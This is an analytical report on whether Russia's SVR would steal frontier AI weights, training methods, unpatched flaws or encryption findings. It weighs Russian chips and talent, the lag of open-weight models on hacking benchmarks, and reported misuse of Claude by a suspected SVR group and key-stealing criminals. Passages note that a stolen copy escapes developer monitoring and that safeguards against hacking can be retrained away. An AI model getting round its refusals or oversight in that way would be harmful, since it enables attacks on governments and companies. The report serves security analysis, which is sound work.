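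This argument is strongest for AI policy and much weaker for other subjects. A lab's executives are unlikely to know much about American terms for ending the war in Ukraine, or how NATO would respond to an attack on Estonia. If those questions matter most to the Kremlin, the SVR's best hackers will keep targeting diplomats, and will target a lab mainly when a negotiation over AI is under way or when the lab has caught some of their colleagues.

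## Russia's AI ambitions and whether it could use a stolen model

To use a stolen model, the SVR would need computers to run it and engineers to set it up. Russia probably has enough of both to run a frontier model, but nowhere near enough computers to build one.

### What Putin has asked for

Putin signed Russia's first national AI strategy on 10 October 2019. The decree told the government to set aside money for the strategy in every budget up to 2030, according to a translation by CSET (2019), a research centre at Georgetown University. In February 2024 he signed about 40 pages of changes. One of them described the sanctions of the previous two years as a source of new challenges, according to TASS. On 26 November 2026 he proposed revising the strategy again to extend it to 2036, along with a national action plan.

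Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ* (2026) reports that Putin described shortages of electricity, power grids and components as the bottleneck for AI. He was speaking at the annual AI conference of Sber, a state-owned bank that is one of Russia's two main AI developers. The other is Yandex, best known for its search engine.

In January Putin had already told the government to approve a national plan by 1 June for using AI in the economy and public administration, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). Almost six months after that deadline he was still proposing a plan, so either the first one was late or the new one is a different document. Business Magazine's *Putin* (2025) reports an earlier complaint that Russia's technology projects were moving too slowly and that officials had not carried out his order to assess how self-sufficient key industries were.

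In February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission on AI. Its members include the FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, and Sber's chief executive, German Gref, according to Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site. Infobae's *Putin nombró al jefe del FSB, al ministro de Defensa* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, is also a member, and that the commission's work covers foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on), computing capacity, electronics and energy.

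The commission somewhat resembles the Soviet one that turned engineers' requests into instructions for spies, since it brings people who want technology together with the head of a security service. But neither outlet mentions any role in collecting foreign secrets, and Infobae's list of members, which may be incomplete, doesn't include the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin. If the commission did want something stolen, the FSB, which is represented on it, might offer to do it.

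Putin's main demand is independence from foreign technology. He said in November that Russia must not be in a position where somebody "presses a button" and everything stops working. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of people without their noticing. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), he demanded in April that Russia carry out the full cycle of developing and training foundation models without foreign software libraries.

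A stolen American model would meet only part of this demand. Its developer couldn't switch off a copy in a Russian data centre, but the copy would still have foreign values, and Russia couldn't present it as its own achievement. Sber publishes the weights of its main models, so outsiders could inspect a disguised copy, and the original developer might well recognise it. A stolen model would therefore be more suitable for a secret government network than for a public product.

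Putin has also become less emphatic about leading the field. In 2017 he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he said in November 2026 that the situation had changed radically and that even the latest generation of AI didn't guarantee technological superiority. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) adds that he talked about the rising cost of the most advanced models, their doubtful profits, and the risk to banks that finance them. Russia can't afford the best models, so he has an obvious reason to play them down, but if he means what he says, he is less likely to press the SVR to steal one.

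At a security forum near Moscow on 28 May 2026, Naryshkin mentioned IT corporations' predictions that AI could affect the strategic balance and nuclear deterrence, according to Veridica's *The Kremlin is concerned about its growing technological gap with Ukraine*. He used them mainly to warn the West about Russia's nuclear weapons, but Russia would still badly want to know whether the companies had evidence for their predictions.

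### Russian models and their Chinese relatives

Sber and Yandex both say they have trained large models from scratch, without using another company's weights. Other Russian developers have started from Chinese models.

| Model | Starting point | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sber's GigaChat Ultra Preview (November 2025) | From scratch, according to Sber | Public |
| Yandex's Alice AI LLM (introduced October 2025) | Another developer's open-weight model, then full training on Yandex's own data, according to a model catalogue | Private |
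| Yandex's Alice AI Foundation LLM (September 2026) | From scratch, according to Yandex | Public |
| T-pro-it-1.0 | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Public |

The first row comes from CNews (2025) and the third from CNews (September 2026), both of which report what the companies told CNews. The catalogue is LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, a second-hand source that doesn't name the model Yandex began with. The last row comes from the developers' description of *T-pro-it-1.0*.

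Universities do the same with Chinese models. Tihomirov and Chernyshev's *Ruadapt* (2025) describes a method they developed at Moscow State University for adapting models such as Qwen3 to Russian. The method replaces the tokenizer, the part of the model that splits text into pieces, and needs much less computing than training a new model.

This weakens the official claim of independence, but it also means that Russian engineers have practice in retraining and running foreign models. They would need much the same skills to use a stolen one.

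Sber's own tests give a rough idea of how good its models are. They compare *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well a model fixes bugs in real software, GigaChat scored 42.6 and DeepSeek 44.8. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, GigaChat scored 13.48 and DeepSeek 29.21. Typing commands is a large part of hacking, so Sber's model was weak at one of the things the Russian services would most want.

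Sber released its successor, GigaChat 4, in November 2026. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* reports that the model tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks and gained 15 points in agentic work, meaning long tasks done with little supervision. The comparison covers four Chinese models and one French model, but no American ones.

Independent results are older and less favorable. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini (excerpted on the blog Climateer Investing, 2025). The article also cites a Stanford University index of countries' strength in AI, which placed Russia 28th out of 36. These results predate GigaChat 4 and Yandex's latest model, so they may understate what Russian companies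 can do now.

Russians disagree about how far their country trails the leaders in AI. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) reports that industry leaders put the gap at about six months. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that a government-linked centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China. The six-month estimate looks optimistic, since executives have customers to reassure. The LM Arena result also fits the longer estimate better, since a country six months behind should beat models that its rivals have already replaced.

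### Chips and people

Russia lost access to the companies that make the best AI chips after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States banned exports to Russia of chips made with American equipment or designs, and threatened foreign manufacturers that broke the rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The US commerce secretary said she could essentially shut down SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, if it supplied Russia. Nvidia stopped supplying Russia almost at once, according to RFE/RL (2025). An expert close to Sber's AI team told RFE/RL that, until then, Russia had a chance of becoming a world leader in AI image generation.

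A Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, found that Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84% lower than before the war. Some smuggled chips probably don't appear in the data, so the real fall may be smaller. A Moscow AI executive told the Journal that companies could get advanced chips only through "hacks" such as intermediaries. Another expert, Podorozhnyy, said that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

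Smaller purchases do get through. Sokolov describes a machine that the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers presented in December 2025 as the country's most powerful AI platform. Its data sheet allows for up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States bars from export to Russia. The data sheet doesn't show how many of these machines Delta has sold, or with how many chips, but Delta probably expected to get the chips, since it designed a product to use them.

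Russia is unlikely to make its own advanced chips soon. Sokolov writes that the government plans to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030, while leading AI companies use 3-nanometre chips. A smaller number generally means a newer process that fits more computing into the same space.

KCSI claims that Russian production lags 13-fold behind China and 33-fold behind the United States, but it gives no source for either number and doesn't explain what they measure. They can hardly be counts of advanced AI chips, because Russia makes essentially none and the gap would be far more than 13-fold. They could refer to chips of all kinds, to spending or to a score in some index. Until their source is known, they add little to the clearer evidence that Russia depends on smuggled chips.

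Russia has also lost many of the people who could use scarce chips well. Technology specialists fled after the invasion, and Sokolov thinks the Defence Ministry's AI festival for cadets is partly an attempt to train loyal replacements. KCSI adds that Russia has imprisoned scientists on fabricated spying charges, which discourages others from working with foreigners. Russian researchers therefore learn less through conferences and joint projects, and the SVR could steal some of what they would once have learned openly.

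Putin said in November that Russian researchers are among the most cited in the world in AI, but a few well-known scientists could account for that. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says Russia's research spending has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010, and describes GigaChat as a niche product sold mainly to the state. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service says Russia is neglecting almost all non-military sectors as the war drags on. Large data centres for civilian AI would have to compete with weapons for funding.

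### Running a model takes far less than training one

A computer running a model has to keep the weights in its chips' memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and manufacturers often put eight in one server, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. One server could therefore just hold the model, though two would leave plenty of room for users' text and the model's working data.

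Developers of closed frontier models don't publish the models' sizes, so a trillion parameters is only a plausible round number. A model three times as large would need three to about six servers. Sber's instructions for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra provide a check on this arithmetic. Sber spreads that model's 432 billion parameters, at one byte each, over eight chips. One of Delta's machines, if it really had all 20 chips, would have 2,820 gigabytes of memory and could hold two copies of the trillion-parameter model.

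Training time depends mainly on how much arithmetic the chips can do. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the developer has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a large training run uses only about 40% of that. Together, the chips do 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁸, operations a second, so training would take 125 million seconds, or about four years.

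| Chips | What they could do |
|---|---|
| 8 H200s | Just hold a trillion-parameter model |
| 16 H200s | Run it comfortably for a small group |
| 1,000 H100s | Train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 40 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Train it in about four years |
| 100,000 H100s | Train it in just under five months |

Nobody would spend four years on a training run, because the model would be out of date before it was finished. A company with 10,000 chips would train a smaller model. In three months, the chips could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixteenth of the amount in the example. The 10,000 figure is an assumption, and Russia may have more or fewer chips than that in places where one developer could use them together.

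Thousands of training chips exchange results at every step, so they need a fast network, a large and steady supply of power, and usually a single site. Servers that run a model can work separately, so a spy service can benefit from an intermediary who brings in just 16 chips. A Russian company would need thousands of such deliveries to train a frontier model. KCSI says more generally that models trained elsewhere can run on far less sophisticated hardware.

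### What Russia could do with the weights

A Russian agency with a copied model and a few servers could quickly use it for work that involves few people and a lot of text or code. Hackers could use it to write and test their tools, and analysts could use it to translate and sort intercepted messages. Neither use requires a public product or a model whose answers match the state's view of Russian history.

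A private copy on a server inside Russia would also prevent the developer from watching how hackers used it. Anthropic could watch the hackers it associates with Midnight Blizzard because they used Claude through its own service. The same engineers who adapt Chinese models could retrain the copy so that it no longer refused to help with hacking. A good open-weight model offers the same privacy without a theft, so the benefit of stealing a model would be whatever extra ability it had.

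Russian officials have a similar problem with secrecy. Sokolov reports that in December 2025 Igor Ashmanov, a Russian software entrepreneur, warned Putin that officials were using superior Western models for daily work and would inevitably leak state secrets. Running a leading American model on a closed Russian government network would remove much of that risk while giving officials the quality they evidently want.

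Such a model would be less obviously useful to Russian forces at the front. The state armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 calls for AI in air defence, communications, nuclear forces and robotic weapons, but Sokolov says the army is currently focused on machine vision that helps drones find targets despite jamming. The V2U drone, for example, carries a small Nvidia Jetson computer. A trillion-parameter model wouldn't fit on any computer a small drone could carry, though engineers on the ground could use it to help write the drone's software.

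Russia is so short of chips that instructions for building a large training cluster, like those in the Google files that Linwei Ding stole, would be much less useful to it than weights. But training methods that require fewer chips would be valuable. If a lab had found a way to train the model in the example with a fifth of the operations, 10,000 chips could do it in under ten months instead of four years. Sber has been working on similar savings. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is about 40% smaller than its predecessor and scores much higher in coding, and Sber says it also uses memory more efficiently. The SVR would therefore have a good reason to steal a method that reduced the computation needed for training, and an engineer could describe one in a conversation.

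### Obstacles to using a stolen model

Weights are also hard to use without the software that runs them. Developers of open-weight models usually publish that software and instructions with the weights, as Sber does. A closed model may have an unusual design and may run on chips that Russia doesn't have, such as the ones Google designs for itself. Good engineers could work out some of the design from the weights, but stolen code would save them a lot of time. The SVR would therefore need access to more than one part of the lab's systems.

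Serving the public would take many more chips than serving a spy service. If a pair of servers with 16 chips produces roughly 5,000 words a second and each user needs about 20 words a second, the pair could serve 250 people at once, enough for a fairly large team of hackers or analysts. The real numbers depend heavily on the model's design. Under the same assumptions, a national service with 50,000 simultaneous users would need 200 pairs, or 3,200 chips. Agents that work for hours without a person reading along would need far more. Putin said in November that he wants AI throughout the economy, but a stolen model would do little about the shortage of chips and power that he complained of in the same speech.

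A stolen model would also lose its advantage quickly. According to CNews, Yandex's 80-billion-parameter model of September 2026 answers factual questions about as well as a closed model three times its size that the company had introduced less than a year earlier. Sber's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 8.6 to 42.6 between two versions of GigaChat. Both companies ran the tests themselves, but if Russian developers can improve this fast with few chips, the leading labs and the Chinese open-weight developers can presumably improve at least as fast.

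A stolen model's age matters less for some purposes than for others. A model that can translate Ukrainian radio traffic well will still do it a year later. Hackers have more reason to want the newest model, because the companies they attack will be using newer models to find and fix their weaknesses.

The SVR could try to keep up by stealing each new version, but each large transfer would give the lab another chance to notice. It could instead steal once, when a lab's model was well ahead of anything available for free, and use it intensively for a few months. For that, Moscow would need to have the servers and engineers ready, and to have decided what to use the model for, before the theft.

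## What Russia can get without breaking in, and what it cannot

Russian developers already build on Chinese open-weight models, some of which come fairly close to the best American ones, so a stolen model would be useful only for what it can do beyond the Chinese ones. Russian hackers have also used American models through ordinary accounts. But the labs hold some things that Russia can't download or use through an account, and a spy service would have more reason to steal those.

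### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index Epoch used, which combines many tests, the average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap in ability may be larger than "four months" suggests.

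Hacking ability matters more to a spy service than general ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it with short tasks that each need one skill and with long attacks on simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, two leading Chinese models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, gives a newer figure that covers Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

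| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, several tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

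The October figure may mean that the gap in hacking ability has stopped closing. AISI had warned that its July results didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. But Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, which could explain some of the difference.

The free models are also further behind on the hardest tasks than their average scores suggest. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the code that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24%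 for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, which is the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 did better at attacking a small, weakly defended network that AISI calls The Last Ones. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that attack. Kimi K3 completed it in July, but only once in ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times.

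A test by the evaluation company Vals, reported by WIRED, found a smaller gap. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Chinese open-weight model from DeepSeek reached 73% of the objectives in two simulated networks, and a restricted-access OpenAI model reached 81%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of that scenario's 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

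That harder scenario resembles the SVR's SolarWinds operation, so a service that specialises in such operations would notice the difference more than most criminals would.

### What Russian hackers have used so far

The known Russian cases involve models well short of the best. The GRU's APT28 queried a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. According to KCSI, the group's malware contacted the model during an intrusion and received commands written for that victim, so the hackers didn't have to prepare every command in advance. Security software also finds it harder to recognise commands that change from one victim to the next.

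The model ran on the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. KCSI takes this as a sign that Russia can't develop an equivalent of its own, but convenience explains the choice just as well. This version of the model has 32 billion parameters and would fit on a single good chip, so the GRU could almost certainly have run a copy itself.

KCSI also gives some details of the cases that Google and OpenAI reported. Russian state hackers used Gemini partly to research hosting providers and identify weaknesses, and others used ChatGPT to improve and debug Windows malware in small steps. The hackers seem mostly to have saved time on work they already knew how to do. The companies suspended accounts that they linked to malware, disinformation and intelligence analysis, so the main drawback of relying on these services was that the companies could cut off access.

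Hackers whom Anthropic associates with Midnight Blizzard used only the company's ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the 2026 campaign. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards.

Interest in the free alternatives is growing. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be made to help with hacking. The software company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work. Many people on such forums are probably criminals rather than state hackers, but KCSI says Russian services often co-opt criminals in exchange for protection from prosecution.

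### Models that Russia can't rent

The American labs withhold some models, or some versions of them, from most customers. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small group of large American firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

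Much of the advantage a thief could gain seems to come from these restricted models. A post that Mediafax reproduced gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. If those scores are comparable with the July results, Kimi K3 was only about six to nine points behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which paying customers could use, and about 25 points behind the restricted Mythos Preview.

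Safeguards widen the gap further. AISI and CAISI test closed models with safeguards switched off to find out the most the models can do, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse many hacking requests. A Russian hacker who rents a closed model therefore gets less capability than its test score suggests. He can usually remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so he gets roughly the full capability that was tested.

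AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the best idea of what the newest closed models can do without safeguards. Zero Energy simulates the well-protected network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, which roughly describes an AI lab. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models took over the research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

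AISI listed many reasons for caution, including that nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, that the network was small and had no real users, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Still, a spy service would very much want a model with this ability and no safeguards.

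Russia could try to steal access to a model instead of its weights. Anthropic found that criminals had used a company's stolen AI account key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key from an approved customer of a restricted model would be worth much more, and the thief would not need the servers required to run a stolen copy. But the developer could watch what the thief did and cut off access.

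Organizations outside the labs also have such access. AISI, CAISI and the NSA test advanced models for their governments, and the approved companies use restricted models on their own software. A service that found OpenAI or Anthropic too difficult a target might try one of these instead.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Hackers value security flaws most when the software's makers don't know about them, because there is no fix to install. The labs now find such flaws in large numbers. Anthropic reported that Claude had found more than 500 in well-tested open-source software. Anthropic then worked with Mozilla for two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 more in the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the highly severe Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

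That model is available to ordinary customers. After Mozilla got access to the stronger Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

When a lab's model finds a software flaw, the lab holds a description of how to break into other people's computers until a fix is released. A thief could use that description without running the model, so Russia's shortage of chips wouldn't matter, and a few pages of text are far easier to steal than a set of weights. Russia also has a market for such material, which includes the broker Operation Zero.

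The window is often short. Mozilla evidently works quickly, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source program may take much longer. The lab also has to tell the software's makers what it found, so a spy could look for the same report at Mozilla or in a volunteer's mailbox. The advantage of targeting the lab is that it holds reports on many programs at once.

Once a fix is public, the lab's secrets matter less, because a hacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong, then attack people who haven't installed it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model produced working attacks from eight of them. Anthropic's public models could also do this with their safeguards off, but less often.

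By October a free model could do some of this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Russia has little need to steal anything for this kind of work.

Lambert (2026) recounts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the same month brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people began to call it "Black October". He cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to break-ins were under strain. When fixes arrive faster than organisations can install them, a hacker with a free model has more targets and less need for flaws that only a lab knows about.

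### What the NSA said about encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that leading AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger standards. The next day the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies had issued a rare joint statement in support.

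The NSA's warning was more qualified than some coverage suggested. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the agency called the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", a significant threat. (Quantum computers, still in development, could eventually break many of today's codes.) The Reuters article in Khaleej Times applied that description only to the AI discoveries.

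In a separate statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They reached that conclusion together with the companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, and did not identify the encryption systems affected. Their wording could refer to a serious weakness in a little-used system, or to a weakness in a common one that nobody can yet exploit.

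Outsiders know almost nothing else. An American official told the Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the highly theoretical findings Anthropic published that week. The official declined to name the companies that reported the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual". Joseph Hall of Quantum Secure Encryption, which sells stronger encryption, said the government was not claiming that anything was broken.

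If one of the discoveries proved practical, it could be worth more to the SVR than a model. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Upgrading encryption doesn't protect messages that have already been copied. A software flaw loses most of its value once people install the fix, but a method of breaking a code could keep opening old messages indefinitely, including the diplomatic traffic that the SVR has always wanted.

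Russia would also have a defensive reason to want the discovery. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so Russian officials would want to know whether American companies have found weaknesses in any encryption Russia uses, even if the method was too slow or expensive for Russia to use itself.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that AI companies have recently proved hackable, so thieves might be able to take their code-breaking methods. As with training methods, a well-placed researcher might also explain one to a spy. But the agencies expect criminals and America's adversaries to get AI with these abilities eventually, so Russia may then be able to make similar discoveries without stealing them.

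### Whether a few months' lead is worth stealing

The case against stealing weights is that open-weight models arrive within months, are free to obtain and carry no risk of getting caught. They are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a free model will soon do the job, an officer who proposes a difficult theft has to explain what Russia would gain by having the capability a few months earlier.

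The SVR's hackers also get much of what they want through fake invitations and stolen passwords, and a rented or free model is good enough for that work. In June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave Moscow another reason to wait. CyberScoop reports that they expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, whatever the companies did to restrict them. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) describes the timeline as "not years, it is months" but cites no secret evidence for the forecast.

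But a hacking model becomes less valuable as defenders fix the flaws it can find. Suppose a new model can find 100 flaws in a widely used program, and the program's makers, who have early access to the model, fix 20 a month. Someone who steals the model on the first day can look for all 100, while someone who waits four months for an equally good free model will find only 20 left. These numbers are invented, and real programs gain new flaws as their makers change them, but waiting hurts the hacker more than a comparison of test scores would suggest.

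There is some evidence that early access helps firms fix flaws faster. The post reproduced by Mediafax also summarises a paper on 13 American firms that received Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The gain was only about 40% in a comparison with 26 large firms outside China, and Anthropic chose the 13, so the true effect is uncertain. A thief who took the model in those months would have been looking for the same flaws as some of the world's richest companies, but most of the SVR's usual targets, such as foreign ministries and drone makers, were not among the 13.

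A short lead can also have lasting results. Once hackers are inside a network, they don't need the best model to stay there. In the SolarWinds case, the SVR read its victims' files for months. If a stolen model got the SVR into a few ministries before the fixes came out, its officers might still be reading their email long after the model was out of date.

This makes a restricted hacking model a much better target than a general-purpose one. Unfixed flaws and encryption findings are better targets still, because there is no free version to wait for and they are useful without large data centres. An SVR officer who thought this way would look for the people at a lab who search for security flaws, and for the companies and agencies that receive their reports.

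His calculation would change if the supply of free models ended. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety tests with selected security partners, because the model was so good at hacking. A two-week delay matters little, but if Chinese companies or the Chinese government decided to keep the strongest models private, Russia would have to ask Beijing for access or find another way to get them.

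## What known incidents show, and how much the lack of a known SVR break-in proves

Nobody has publicly reported that the SVR broke into a frontier AI developer or recruited one of its employees. The closest known case is still the SVR's 2023 break-in at Microsoft, a major AI supplier. In 2026, Russian or Russian-speaking operators came near the labs in other ways.

### The hackers who used Claude

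Anthropic associates GTG-20006, a group it caught misusing its models, with Midnight Blizzard. The company's September 2026 report covers cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but Anthropic doesn't give a date for this one. Microsoft dates the group's hotel campaign from May 2026.

Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and attacks. They were ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The true number is probably higher, because the group scanned the systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

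| Target | What the group did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic and government staff | Took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute |
| At least two former senior Ukrainian officials | Took over their WhatsApp accounts to copy conversations |
| Drone industry | Copied the mailboxes of at least two component makers, targeted a military drone maker, and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system |
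| At least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi | Used them to reach guests connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers |
| A North African government technology authority | Took more than 300,000 identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies |

Anthropic lists no AI developer among the kinds of organisation the hackers targeted. This is limited evidence, because Anthropic learned about the targets from what the hackers did with Claude. Hackers who wanted to break into Anthropic would be reckless to plan it with Claude. The list is better evidence about OpenAI or Google, which the group could have scouted with Claude as it scouted ministries. But a careful intelligence service might keep its most sensitive work off American products altogether.

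Microsoft had already described the hotel campaign, under the name CaptiveCrunch, when Anthropic published its report. According to The Insider, an investigative news site that covers Russia, Microsoft said in an August report that hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard had intercepted hotel Wi-Fi traffic around the world, and that AI had helped with a significant part of the group's work. Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions to Claude, and Microsoft could see what reached the victims' devices, so the two accounts together make it fairly certain that the operation happened much as they describe.

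They are less useful for identifying who was behind it. Martin notes that Anthropic cited Microsoft's finding that the activity belonged to Storm-2945, which Microsoft considers a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic's cautious attribution may therefore add little to Microsoft's judgement. Microsoft had also noticed similarities to an earlier operation by the GRU's Forest Blizzard.

If Microsoft is wrong about the group, the drone theft would be easy to explain, since military technology is a usual GRU target. The best recent evidence that the SVR steals AI software would disappear. Most of the other targets, such as embassies, think tanks and people connected with US foreign policy, would interest either service.

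The group was in effect a customer of the lab, and Anthropic reports no attempt by the group to compromise the company's own systems or staff. But the hotel campaign shows that an intelligence service can reach a company's people without attacking the company itself. AI executives also stay in hotels, often for the conferences and summits where governments discuss AI.

### The criminals who wanted an unreleased model

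The only Russian speakers publicly known to have targeted a frontier lab's unreleased model seem to have wanted money. Anthropic calls them GTG-50020 and describes them as a financially motivated "actor", which could mean one person or several. They had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. In one case they took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale.

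They then turned to the AI industry. They tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over the access keys it held, including keys to several developers' models. Such keys let a thief use the models at the victim's expense, and the developer sees the activity as the victim's. The attackers switched to the stolen keys to continue attacking the same company and others. Somebody then used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with much the same approach each time. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attacks worked.

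Anthropic describes the goal as access to a Claude model it had not yet released, not a copy of the weights. The attackers tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Every key they used had come from a customer, and Anthropic says its own systems were never compromised.

GTG-50020 and GTG-20006 had different aims. The hackers with the suspected link to the SVR used models available to any customer and focused on Ukrainian officials and drones, while the criminals wanted to obtain an unreleased model, or at least use it before anyone else. Anthropic says that other groups have also tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, so people with fewer resources than a spy service are already attacking the organisations around the labs.

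Anthropic has probably not seen all the groups that tried, because it would rarely notice attackers who used another company's model.

### Whether criminals like these work for the state

Nobody has published evidence that GTG-50020 works for the Russian state. Anthropic reports no such tie and doesn't say who the attackers are or where they live. Their language is weak evidence of one, since another group in the same report, which sold fake access to Claude and stole its customers' passwords, spoke both Russian and Ukrainian. GTG-50020 and the suspected SVR group both broke into companies that serve hotels, but this is probably a coincidence, because GTG-50020 wanted data to sell and the suspected SVR group wanted to find particular guests.

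Ties between Russian criminals and Russian services in general are better documented. KCSI says the services often co-opt criminals, and the FBI sees them relying more on criminals and other "disposable agents" for secret work abroad. But most criminals presumably steal for themselves most of the time, so these patterns make a tie possible in any one case but don't make it likely.

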